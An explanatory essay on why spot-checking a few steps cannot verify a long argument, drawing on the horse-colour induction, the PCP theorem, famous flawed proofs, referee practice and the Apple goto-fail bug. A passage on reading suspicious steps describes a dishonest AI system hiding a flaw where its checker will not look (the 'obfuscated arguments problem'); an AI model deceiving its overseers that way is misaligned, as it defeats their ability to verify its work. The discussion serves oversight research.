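# Why Informal Arguments Cannot Be Verified by Spot-Checking Their Steps

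## Checking an argument by reading a sample of its steps

An informal argument is a piece of reasoning in ordinary language. Its author moves from premises to a conclusion through a series of inferences and relies on the reader to follow each one. Most published mathematical proofs are informal in this sense, and so are legal opinions, policy analyses and the long written answers that AI systems produce. A formal proof, by contrast, is written in symbols, and every line follows from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list, so a computer program can check it.

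Reading a few randomly chosen steps of a long argument, and accepting the whole if they hold up, takes less time than reading all of it carefully. Auditors check invoices this way, and factories check batches of parts. Sampling works for them because they want to know roughly what share of the items is faulty, and they can tolerate a small share. But a conclusion reached through a chain of inferences depends on every step, so one bad inference can ruin the argument even if all the others are faultless, and a small sample will probably miss it.

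### A false proof about horses

A well-known puzzle, now usually presented as a proof that all horses have the same colour, illustrates the difficulty. The mathematician George Pólya set a version of it as an exercise in a 1954 book. The proof uses mathematical induction, which establishes that a statement holds for every number by showing that it holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for some number n, it also holds for n + 1.

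The statement to be proved is that in any group of n horses, all the horses have the same colour. This is clearly true for a group of one. Suppose it is true for groups of n, and take a group of n + 1. If one horse leaves, the n that remain share a colour, by assumption. If that horse returns and a different one leaves, the n that remain again share a colour. Some horses belong to both sets of n, so the two sets have the same colour, and all n + 1 horses match.

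The argument works only if at least one horse stays in the field both times. This happens with three or more horses but not with two, where horse B stands alone in the field, then horse A does, and nothing connects the colour of one to the colour of the other. So the move from one horse to two fails. Every later move is correct, because if any two horses matched, any three would too.

Written out in full for 1,000 horses, the induction starts from a fact about single horses and has 999 implications. The first is "if all groups of 1 match, all groups of 2 match", the next is "if all groups of 2 match, all groups of 3 match", and so on up to 1,000. Of these, 998 are correct and one is wrong, and the conclusion is absurd.

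### Steps, validity and kinds of error

A *step* is one inference in an argument, from stated premises to a stated intermediate conclusion. The written-out horse proof has 999 of them. A step has *local validity* if its conclusion follows from its premises, judged without reading the rest of the argument. By the usual test, which Yudkowsky gives in *Validity*, a kind of step is valid if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Adding 2 to both sides of an equation passes this test, but dividing both sides by a quantity that might be zero fails it. His essay *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* gives the example of dividing both sides of xy = xz by x to get y = z. The result is true when x is 2 and y and z are both 3, but when x is 0, y is 4 and z is 17, the step leads from "0 = 0" to "4 = 17".

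Whether a step is valid in this sense doesn't depend on whether its premise and conclusion are true. The step from 2 horses to 3 is valid although both are false. A reader who opened the horse proof at that step would still object, because everybody has seen horses of different colours. But if the subject were unfamiliar, the reader could judge only the inference and would find nothing wrong with it.

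Researchers who train AI systems to check reasoning think of it in much the same way. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a reasoning trace as a finite sequence of steps and runs a trained checker over it from the beginning. The checker outputs the position of the first faulty step, or infinity if it finds none. The framework explicitly assumes that a checker can judge each step locally, given the problem and the steps before it. This is a looser sense of "local" than in a formal proof, because the context for step 900 includes all 899 earlier steps.

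A *fatal flaw* is an error that must be repaired before the argument establishes its conclusion. A *harmless error* is one that can be corrected without changing the conclusion or the main line of the argument. Writing "411" for "412" somewhere in the horse proof would be harmless. An *essential step* is one whose failure makes the argument fail. All 999 steps of the horse proof are essential, because the chain runs through each of them. An aside about the most common colour of horses would not be essential, and a mistake in it would not affect the argument. People often give fatally flawed proofs of true statements. The flaw does not make the statement false, but it means the proof gives no reason to believe it.

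To *spot-check* an argument is to judge the whole of it by examining a small random sample of its steps.

### The odds of landing on the bad step

Suppose first that a reader recognises a bad step whenever she reads one. If an argument has N steps, one of them bad, and she reads q different steps at random, her chance of finding the flaw is q/N. If she reads 20 of the horse proof's 999 steps, her chance is about 2%. This chance grows in proportion to the number of steps she reads, so she needs to read 500 for an even chance and about 950 for a 95% chance, which leaves only about 49 unread.

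A small sample is likely to catch a bad step if bad steps are common. When a fraction b of the steps is bad, the chance that q readings include at least one of them is close to 1 − (1 − b)^q. If a tenth of the steps were bad, this would be 1 − 0.9^q, which passes 95% at q = 29. The formula does not depend on the argument's length, so 29 readings would be enough for 1,000 steps or a million. In general, 95% confidence takes roughly 3/b readings. For a single bad step in 999, that gives about 3,000 readings, three times the number of steps in the argument. The formula is no longer useful in this case because it allows the same step to be picked twice, and the reader has to read nearly every step.

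If a reader checks 29 randomly sampled steps and finds no errors, then probably fewer than a tenth of the steps are bad. That is useful to know about an author. But one bad step is enough to invalidate the argument, and the sample gives almost no evidence about whether there is one.

The later steps don't reveal the flaw either. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses AI agents that carry out long tasks one step at a time, and it includes a theorem for agents that get no signal about whether their steps are correct. In that model, an agent behaves the same way after a wrong step as after a right one, so nothing later shows the error. Likewise, steps 2 to 999 of the horse proof read exactly as they would if step 1 were sound.

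### How the text is cut into steps

The figure of 999 comes from writing out the induction case by case. The textbook version has only two steps, the case of one horse and the general move from n to n + 1. The general step is the bad one, and a reader who picks a step at random will pick it half the time. She still has to notice that it fails for n = 1 even though it is right for every other value of n, which is the whole difficulty of the puzzle.

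One could also cut more finely. Each of the 999 implications contains about five smaller inferences: lead a horse out, apply the assumption, lead out another, apply the assumption again, join the two groups. That gives 4,995 steps, of which one is bad, and 20 random readings now find it only 0.4% of the time. But these readings are shorter. A reader who spends the same effort as before gets through 100 of them, and her chance is back at 2%. With a single flaw, the chance of landing on it depends on the share of the text she reads, however she divides the text up. (This assumes that the pieces are of about equal length.)

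The share of correct steps, however, depends on how an argument is divided. The same horse proof is 50%, 99.9% or 99.98% correct depending on how it is divided into steps, so a statement that nearly all the steps of an argument are right carries little information unless the reader knows how its author counted them. Checkers of AI reasoning have no agreed unit. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes methods that check single steps and others that check larger blocks fitted to the structure of the task. It adds that finding the earliest error remains hard even for strong checkers that examine the reasoning piece by piece.

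### Readers who make mistakes

Readers sometimes miss a bad step even when they read it. If a reader notices a bad step 60% of the time, her chance of finding the flaw by reading 20 of the 999 steps at random falls from 2% to 1.2%. If she reads all 999 steps, her chance is 60%.

She will also object to steps that are sound. If she wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, the chance that she flags at least one when she reads 20 steps of a sound argument is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. For the flawed horse proof, the chance that she flags at least one step is almost the same, a little under 65%. A flag is therefore almost no evidence of a flaw until somebody checks whether the step is wrong. If she initially gave the argument a 30% chance of being flawed, an unchecked flag should raise that to only 30.1%. Reading every step does not solve this problem, because over the full proof she would wrongly flag about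 50 sound steps and perhaps also flag the one flawed step.

The rates of 60% and 5% are assumptions, but they can be compared with some measured figures. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs from ordinary language into Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Experts read 137 of the students' proofs and found that 57 (42%) had at least one wrong step, 24 were correct but incomplete, and 56 were fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 (20%) as containing an error. A checker with a false-alarm rate of 5% per step would have about the same chance of wrongly flagging a correct proof of only four or five steps. These figures come from student proofs with a marking rubric, so they do not carry over directly to a hundred-page argument by a specialist, but they suggest that a substantial prior chance of error and regular false alarms are both plausible.

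Repeated checks can make up for an unreliable reader. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives the formula. Let p_a be the chance that a check passes a bad step, and p_r the chance that it rejects a sound one. After a step has passed t independent checks, the odds that it is bad are the original odds multiplied by (p_a/(1 − p_r))^t. These odds fall with each check only if bad steps pass less often than sound ones. For the reader above, the factor is 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, so passing five independent checks cuts the odds that a step is bad to about a seventy-fifth of their original value. The checks have to be independent, though, and five readers with the same training may well overlook the same thing. Repetition also helps only with the steps that somebody reads, so checking 20 steps of the horse proof leaves the other 979 as doubtful as before.

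### How little a clean check proves

Bayes' rule turns these chances into a change of opinion. Multiply the odds that the argument is flawed by the chance of a clean check if it is flawed, divided by the chance of a clean check if it is sound. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, which is odds of 3 to 7, and suppose for the moment that she is the ideal reader again. A sound argument always gives her a clean check. An argument with one bad step in 999 gives her a clean check with probability 979/999, or 98%. So the chance that it is flawed becomes

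0.3 × 0.98 / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7) = 29.6%.

She has read 20 steps with perfect judgment, and her estimate has moved by less than half a percentage point. If she had started from 42%, the share of student proofs in *LeanSide* with a wrong step, she would have ended at about 41%.

If a tenth of a flawed argument's steps are bad, a check of 20 steps finds nothing wrong with probability 0.9^20, or 12%, and a clean check lowers the probability that the argument is flawed from 30% to about 5%. For the fallible reader, who catches 60% of bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, a clean check lowers it to between 11% and 12%. If a flawed argument has only one bad step, her clean check lowers it only to 29.8%.

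In practice she does not know which case she is in. Suppose the 30% is split evenly between careless arguments, with a tenth of their steps bad, and careful arguments with a single fatal flaw. After a clean check by the ideal reader, the chance that the argument is flawed falls from 30% to about 19%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the careless arguments, which fall from 15% to about 2%, while the chance of a careful argument with one fatal flaw rises from 15% to 17%. Spot-checking mostly filters out careless arguments, leaving sound ones mixed with careful ones that have a single fatal flaw.

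### When a few random places are enough

Formal proofs remove the problem of the fallible reader, because a program checks each step by a fixed rule and each check involves only a few lines. Checking only a sample of the steps is still unsafe. If someone put the 999 steps into symbols, the program would reject only one of them, and checking 20 steps at random would miss it 98% of the time.

Computer scientists usually make this point with a problem called 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause is a condition on three of the variables. A choice of values that satisfies them all is the proof that the answer is yes. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) observe that a checker may have to read the whole proof, since the values may satisfy every clause except the last one checked. Madhu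 Sudan's review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains that the question of whether any mathematical claim has a proof of a given length can be turned into such a list of clauses. A checker who tests one random clause then exposes a false claim only about once in n tries, where n is the number of clauses.

Luca Trevisan's survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* notes that in the standard translation it is always easy to find values that satisfy all but one of the clauses, even when the claim is false. Every false claim therefore has an almost perfect proof in this format, so the horse proof is not unusual.

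In 1992 six computer scientists showed in two papers that a different format avoids this, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* recounts. Arora and Safra, in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, reduced the number of bits a checker must read to below the logarithm of the proof's length. The final result, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), showed that an author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The rewritten proof is longer, but still manageable by theorists' standards. If the claim is true and the author has rewritten a correct proof, the checker always accepts. If the claim is false, the checker rejects with at least some fixed probability, whatever text the author submits. Repeating the check with fresh random choices makes the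 risk of accepting a false claim as small as one likes.

Quanta Magazine compares this to a restaurant bill for a million diners. A checker has to add up every line of an ordinary bill to be sure of the total, but a few queries are enough if the bill is suitably rewritten. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* cites a later result by Johan Håstad in which the checker reads three bits and catches a false claim almost half the time. Twenty such checks, 60 bits in all, would miss a false claim about once in a million, whereas 20 readings of the horse proof miss the flaw 98 times in 100.

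Moshkovitz explains in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* that a mistake in any one implication of an ordinary proof may make the last statement wrong, so a reader has to check every step. In the PCP format, if the last statement is false, almost all the implications fail, so checking one at random will very likely reveal a mistake.

Spot-checking therefore requires two conditions. The first is a *fixed local rule*, an explicit procedure that decides from a bounded piece of text whether a step is valid and gives every reader the same answer. The second is a guarantee that *errors are spread*, so that any attempt to prove a false claim breaks the rule in a constant fraction of places. A proof in the PCP format meets both conditions, an ordinary formal proof meets only the first, and an informal argument meets neither. Competent readers can disagree about whether a step in an informal argument is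 valid, and an author can write 998 good steps and one bad one. The PCP format spreads errors with algebraic codes, which have no equivalent in prose.

Recent work on supervising AI systems finds the same limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how a weak checker can verify the work of a powerful AI system when the work depends on human judgments, treating the human as a black box that answers questions. It shows that the checker can spot-check the answers if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers changes. One of its protocols uses on the order of 1/ε questions, where ε is the fraction of wrong answers that the computation can tolerate. The paper also cites a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that the checker has to check every answer when the output depends on all of them.

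Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness, because human judgment is unreliable and an output that flips with a few mistakes would not mean much. The assumption seems right for tasks that pool many judgments into a score, but it fits arguments badly. It also fits badly with their own opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so that one wrong passage in a thousand changes the verdict. They suggest redundancy as a remedy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against scattered mistakes, but the answers about one passage are still a tiny share of the total, and changing most of that passage's answers would be enough to flip the result.

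### Reading the suspicious steps first

Experienced readers choose which steps to check rather than picking them at random. In an induction, a mathematician checks the smallest case first, because inductions often break there, and she would find the flaw in the horse proof on her first reading. Experienced readers also look for division by something that might be zero, or for a step that the author calls obvious and does not explain.

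The gain can be large. Suppose that half the time the bad step is among the 20 that a reader finds most suspicious. With her 60% chance of noticing it, she finds the flaw in 30% of checks, which is 25 times the rate for random reading. A clean result also lowers a 30% chance that the argument is flawed to about 23%. This is still not much reassurance when something important depends on the argument, but a clean random sample barely lowered the chance at all.

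Choosing the steps that look suspicious helps only to the extent that those steps are more likely to be wrong, and that depends on the reader's knowledge. The 999 steps of the horse proof are identical except for the numbers. Someone who had never seen an induction fail would have no reason to start with the first, and might prefer step 999, where the numbers are large and the conclusion is most surprising. Misprints and clumsy sentences also make suspicion less reliable, because they draw attention to steps that are fine.

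Suspicion can also lead a reader away from the flaw. An author who wants to deceive, or a process that rewards arguments for getting past a reader, will tend to put the flaw where she does not look, so checking the most suspicious steps first does worse than chance. If she instead reads 20 of 999 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of including the bad one wherever it is, because the author cannot know which 20 she will read. Chen and colleagues mention a severe form of this concealment, the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest AI system produces an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Suspicion also fails without dishonesty when the bad step is of a kind that the author and the expert readers have all learned to regard as routine.

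## Mathematical proofs that failed at a single step

Expert readers have accepted bad steps in mathematical proofs, sometimes for decades. In each case below, one inference failed while much of the argument around it was sound, and the bad step closely resembled valid ones.

### Kempe's two colour swaps

In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. He supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, coloured the smaller map with four colours, and tried to put the country back without using a fifth colour. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can take the fourth. The case where its neighbours use all four is harder.

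Kempe swapped colours. Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The countries that can be reached from the red neighbour through only red and green countries form a patch, and swapping red and green throughout this patch leaves a valid colouring. If the patch does not contain the green neighbour, the swap frees red for the missing country. If it does, a chain of red and green countries connects the red and green neighbours and separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The patch of blue and yellow countries around the blue neighbour then cannot include the yellow neighbour, so swapping blue and yellow in that patch frees blue.

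All of this is correct. Suppose the five neighbours are, in order, red, blue, green, yellow and blue, and no swap starting from the red one helps. Then one belt joins red to green and another joins red to yellow. The red–green belt encloses the first blue neighbour, so Kempe could turn it yellow, and the red–yellow belt encloses the other, so he could turn that one green. He made both swaps, which seemed to leave blue free.

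Either swap in Kempe's proof is safe on its own. The only reason for thinking the second swap safe after the first was the red–yellow belt, but the two belts can cross, and the first swap may then recolour some of the yellow countries in that belt. In 1890, after Kempe's proof had gone unrefuted for 11 years, Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which the two swaps together give two neighbouring countries the same colour. Brent notes in *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) that a different faulty proof, by Peter Guthrie Tait, also went unrefuted for 11 years.

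Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours, so it refuted the step but left the theorem open. Kempe could not repair his proof, though Heawood used Kempe's method to show that five colours always suffice. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first correct proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas and a computer check of 1,834 configurations. A reader who spot-checked Kempe's cases of three and four neighbours would have found them correct and learned a technique that made the case of five look routine.

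### Grunwald's rule about powers

Wilhelm Grunwald, a student of the number theorist Helmut Hasse, published a theorem in 1933 about constructing number systems that behave in a chosen way at chosen primes. The theorem relies on the principle that if a whole number has an nth root modulo every power of p, for all but a few primes p, then it has an nth root among the ordinary fractions. Number theorists often infer a fact about ordinary numbers from facts about each prime separately in this way, and here the inference can fail only when n is divisible by 8. Grunwald's proof was wrong, and so was a second proof that George Whaples published in 1942.

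The counterexample is the number 16, with n = 8. The expression x⁸ − 16 factors as

(x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2).

For an odd prime p, one of these factors has a root modulo p whenever 2, −2 or −1 is a square modulo p. At least one of them always is, because −2 is the product of 2 and −1, and the product of two non-squares modulo p is a square. So 16 has an eighth root modulo every odd prime, and the same holds for powers of odd primes. For example, 3 is an eighth root of 16 modulo 7, because its eighth power, 6,561, leaves the same remainder as 16 when divided by 7. But the ordinary eighth root of 16 is the square root of 2, which is irrational.

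Shianghao Wang, a student of Emil Artin at Princeton, discovered in 1948 that Grunwald's theorem was false, 15 years after Grunwald's paper. John Tate, another of Artin's students, later recalled that Wang came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma used in the proof, and an hour or two later had a counterexample to the theorem itself. The students had heard one of the two published proofs in a seminar and noticed nothing wrong. Wang later proved a corrected version that lists the exceptions, now known as the Grunwald–Wang theorem.

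### Kapranov and Voevodsky on strict groupoids

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a paper claiming that strict infinity-groupoids can describe every homotopy type. A homotopy type is a shape considered up to continuous stretching and bending. An infinity-groupoid describes such a shape algebraically by listing its points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those, and so on. The rules for combining paths hold exactly in a strict infinity-groupoid, but only up to a further deformation in a weak one. Strict infinity-groupoids are easier to calculate with.

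In *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* (1998), Simpson argued that strict groupoids cannot describe even the ordinary sphere. Suppose two deformations, a and b, both start and end with the path that stays still at one point. Then a can slide past b on either side, and on the sphere these two slides are different. In a strict groupoid, "a then b" exactly equals "b then a", so both slides become the same equality.

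Simpson wrote that mathematicians had in principle known about this limitation for some time. But Kapranov and Voevodsky had reason to think that the earlier results did not apply to their work. One applied only when every path has an exact inverse, which they did not require. Another covered only the standard way of turning a groupoid into a space, and they had built their own. Simpson gave an argument that covers any reasonable way of doing so.

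The bad step took longer to find. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traces it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which begins "Therefore there exists a sequence of 'elementary' transformations". The sentence claims that if two diagrams stand for the same element of the strict groupoid, then small moves such as rebracketing will turn one into the other. One would expect this if the diagrams were just different ways of writing the same thing. The two slides are a counterexample because they stand for the same element, but no deformation of the sphere's diagrams connects them. Hadzihasanovic also proves a version of the main result in the first half of the 1991 paper, so the fatal flaw is in the second half.

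Others had already suspected that the error was in that lemma. But in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), Simon Henry argues that the main problem is instead that Kapranov and Voevodsky underestimated how complicated their diagrams can be. Specialists who agree that the theorem is false have explained the failure in different ways.

### Why Simpson's counterexample did not settle the matter

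Voevodsky (2014) says in his lecture slides, *Univalent Foundations*, that he remained sure of his theorem until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper. He and Kapranov had considered a similar objection themselves and convinced each other that it did not apply.

He gives two reasons why the situation lasted so long. One is that Simpson could not show where the mistake was. Simpson's own statement is that if two of Kapranov and Voevodsky's propositions are true, then their main conclusion is false. A reader therefore had two long technical arguments with incompatible conclusions and no identified error in either. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, a 2005 paper, still describes Simpson as concluding that one of the two papers must contain an error.

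Some arithmetic shows how weak this evidence can be for a reader who trusts the original authors. Suppose she gives Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof a 10% chance of being flawed and Simpson's a 30% chance. They cannot both be sound, so she rules out that combination. The chance that the original proof is flawed rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%, and she still thinks that Simpson probably made the mistake. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) later reached Simpson's conclusion by a different argument. If that argument also had a 30% chance of being flawed, independently of Simpson's, the figure would rise to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09), or 55%. (The starting chances are invented, and two arguments on the same subject are rarely independent.)

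Heawood's and Wang's counterexamples both located the error. Heawood's map shows exactly which move fails, and anyone can check it with four coloured pencils. Wang's example refutes both a lemma and the theorem, and takes a few lines to verify. Some counterexamples do not locate the error, and how much they should count is a general question about cross-checks, discussed later.

The other reason Voevodsky gives is that he and Kapranov were both well known by 1998. Simpson's paper made other researchers doubtful enough to avoid using the theorem, but nobody challenged either of them about it.

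### Errors that close readers found

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Gerhard Frey, Kenneth Ribet and others had already shown that it follows from a statement about a family of cubic equations known as semistable elliptic curves, and Wiles set out to prove that statement. One step required a precise upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group. He thought he had found one by extending a method that Viktor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach had developed for related problems. The method worked for those problems, but his extension did not give the limit.

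Nick Katz found the gap while refereeing the paper. He sent Wiles frequent questions by email, and Wiles could easily answer nearly all of them, as Greiffenhagen (2023) recounts in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*. One question turned out to have no answer. Katz had missed the same problem when he attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof. Wiles tried to close the gap, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and by September 1994 they were close to giving up. While trying to explain why the method failed, Wiles saw that it provided what he needed to make one of his earlier approaches work. The corrected proof appeared in 1995 as two papers.

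Brent compares this with Henri Poincaré's essay on the three-body problem, which won a prize from the King of Sweden and Norway. Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor preparing it for print, asked about passages he found hard to understand, and in December 1889 Poincaré admitted an error that invalidated his proof that the solar system is stable. The journal's editor had to recall the copies he had already sent out. While correcting the error, Poincaré discovered what mathematicians now call chaos.

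Voevodsky describes a second failure of his own, in a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for every application, and a corrected argument came out in 2006. Voevodsky thought the error went unnoticed because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

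Soon after Spencer Bloch published a paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph of the original with 30 pages.

| Proof | What the bad step claimed | Why it looked right | How long it stood | What exposed it | Could it be repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
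| Kempe, 1879 | Two colour swaps are safe together | Each is safe alone | 11 years | A map on which the swaps clash | No, but others proved the theorem in 1976 |
| Grunwald, 1933 | An nth power at almost every prime is an nth power | True unless 8 divides n | 15 years | The number 16, with n = 8 | Yes, with exceptions added |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991 | Small moves connect any two diagrams of the same element | The diagrams seemed to differ only in notation | 7 years until the counterexample, 22 until Voevodsky accepted it | A counterexample to the theorem | Not as stated, but a version of the first half holds |
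| Voevodsky, 1992–93 | A key lemma | It resembled known arguments | About 7 years | Lectures in which Deligne checked every step | Yes, with a weaker lemma |
| Wiles, 1993 | An extended method limits a Selmer group | The method worked in related problems | Months | A referee's question | Yes, in 1994 |

### How referees read

Journal editors normally ask a referee to check a proof before they publish it. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people about refereeing, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected 100 technical referee reports. His interviewees said refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours or more on one. Because the work is slow, editors usually ask for only one report.

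Referees mostly get an overview of the proof and then read closely where the real difficulty must lie, rather than going line by line. One said that he opens a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, because he has thought about the problem and knows where the difficulty has to be. Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods behind it, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. They skip what seems plausible. One had recently read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and believed the rest.

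A referee who reads the suspicious steps first can miss an error in a step that both author and referee regard as routine. Authors usually check their proofs before submitting them, so the errors that remain tend to be of this kind. One interviewee observed that mistakes must be hidden somewhere because the author, at least, cannot see them.

Interviewees said that referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. Far more often, a referee finds a gap, where she cannot see how one line leads to the next. The author can usually fill it, but sometimes he cannot and withdraws the paper. Occasionally the author remains convinced while the referee does not, and neither can prove the other wrong. One interviewee and a colleague both thought a paper was incorrect, but worked on it for several weeks without finding an error.

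Serious mistakes usually come to light later, when somebody, often the author, tries to use the result or prove it another way. This depends on people using the paper. Brent reports that a paper he published in 1976 contained significant errors that nobody noticed until 1997, when Donald Knuth was revising a textbook, although others had cited the paper several times.

### How often published proofs are wrong

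There is very little good data on how often published mathematics papers contain errors. The best-known figure comes from *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), in which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport uses reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for a journal that summarises published papers. Bergman read the papers carefully, which few of the journal's reviewers do. Lamport went through 51 of the reviews and judged that 17 of the papers, a third, contained an error. He counted incorrect statements that the author believed, but not misprints or mistakes that are easy to correct. When he later extended the count to all 84 of Bergman's reviews, he found 28 errors, again a third.

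Even if these 84 papers were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 44%. They were not random, because they were all in the area of expertise of Bergman, who specialises in ring theory. Lamport acknowledges this, and also that his classification is subjective. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort from having reached the same count. But the second time, he could not decide about one borderline review and classified it so that the total would match, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

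For about ten years, Lamport sometimes said in talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) corrects this to incorrect proofs or theorems, which is a much weaker claim.

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes an attempt to measure error rates on a much larger scale. An automated system screened papers from an online repository, over 37,000 according to the abstract, and compared their proofs with ones that a language model produced. The system flagged errors in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis, 6.1% in category theory and 3.6% in geometric topology. It also flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler.

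These are the rates at which the system flagged papers, and the paper does not report that mathematicians checked a sample of the flags. Across all the fields in the paper's table, the system flagged 4,917 of 48,996 papers, or 10%. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound papers, up to half of the flags could be false alarms. The proof-checking system LeanSide marked 20% of correct student proofs as wrong, and at that rate false alarms could account for every flag. The screening may also miss many real errors, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

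The details give further reason for caution. Four of the seven verdicts on Euler are "both wrong", meaning that the model's own proof failed as well. In one of these, Rivin gives a counterexample based on the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and says the gaps between them are unbounded, but every gap is 1 or 2. The paper's conclusion refers to over 65,000 papers, while its abstract gives 37,000. It also gives the error rate in category theory as 0%. Rivin's system may well have found many genuine errors, but its percentages are not yet reliable enough to confirm or correct Lamport's.

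### Flawed proofs of true theorems

Mathematicians often reply that such errors matter little, because most flawed proofs have true conclusions. The four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, are both true. Lamport's data give this reply some support. Bergman reported an incorrect result in 11 of the 28 papers with errors. The other 17, or 61%, apparently had faulty proofs of results he did not know to be false. On these figures, a reader who believed the results of all 84 papers would have been wrong about 13% of them.

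Still, with 11 in 28 false, a reader who knows only that a proof is flawed should think there is at least a 39% chance that the result is false too. Errors can also spread from one paper to another. Two of the incorrect results among the first 51 papers were incorrect because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. Brent describes a similar chain. In 2016 a refereed journal published an identity about prime numbers that is false, since its two sides evaluate to 1.2159 and 1.2230 at the same point. In 2021 another author built on the argument for this identity to claim a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which may well be true but is still one of the most important open problems in mathematics.

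When a flawed proof has a true conclusion, this is usually because mathematicians choose carefully what to prove. Before Kempe wrote his proof, people had coloured many maps without ever needing a fifth colour. That was good evidence, and Heawood's discovery of the flaw did not weaken it. Such cases therefore give a reason to trust well-supported conjectures, but no reason to trust arguments. They don't help much when someone is reading a long argument for a surprising conclusion, or one on a subject where nobody has comparable evidence from examples.

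### What a list of famous failures leaves out

Famous failures show that a single bad step can survive expert reading for many years, but not how often this happens. Maurice Lecat's 1935 list of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, for example, does not indicate how many proofs were sound.

Such lists also favour certain kinds of error. Mathematicians read and use important papers more, so they find more of the mistakes in them, while an error in a paper that nobody uses may never come to light. Greiffenhagen notes that serious mistakes become stories among mathematicians, especially when a leading journal published them. Errors that last for decades make better stories than errors that a colleague catches in a week, which makes the typical delay look too long. On the other hand, the lists omit errors that nobody has found yet, some of which will have lasted longest. False theorems are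 probably over-represented too, because a counterexample to the conclusion can expose them. When the theorem is true, somebody has to find fault with the proof itself, as Heawood did with Kempe's.

Errors that one can point to are also easier to write about. Brent includes one disputed case, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified what they considered a severe problem in the proof, but Mochizuki denied that there was any gap. The dispute was unresolved when Brent wrote in 2021, so nobody could have filled in a row for it in the table above.

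## One-line software faults that passed code review

In *code review*, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it takes effect, much as a referee checks a proof. One bad line can break a program just as one bad step can invalidate a proof, but programmers can also test a program by running it. Two faults that became public within seven weeks of each other in 2014 show the limits of this advantage. Both were in software that encrypts internet traffic and, as far as anyone knows, were accidents. One was an extra line, and the other was a missing check.

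### Apple's duplicated line

When a browser opens a secure connection, the server sends a certificate that says who it is. In some versions of the exchange it also sends a temporary key, signed with the private key that belongs to the certificate. Anyone can copy a certificate, so this signature is what proves that the server is the certificate's owner. Apple's software had a function to check the signature. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on the Chromium browser, shows the fault. With shorter names, and a comment in place of the later lines, the code looked like this:

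```c
if ((err = update(&hash, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = finish(&hash, &result)) != 0)
    goto fail;
/* ... check the signature ... */
fail:
    return err;
```

The variable `err` holds an error code, and zero means no error. Each `if` carries out one operation and jumps to the label `fail` if that operation returns an error. In C, an `if` without braces controls only the statement right after it, so the first `goto fail` runs only after an error, but the second runs even when there is no error. The second is indented as if it were also part of the `if`, but the compiler, which turns the code into a working program, ignores indentation.

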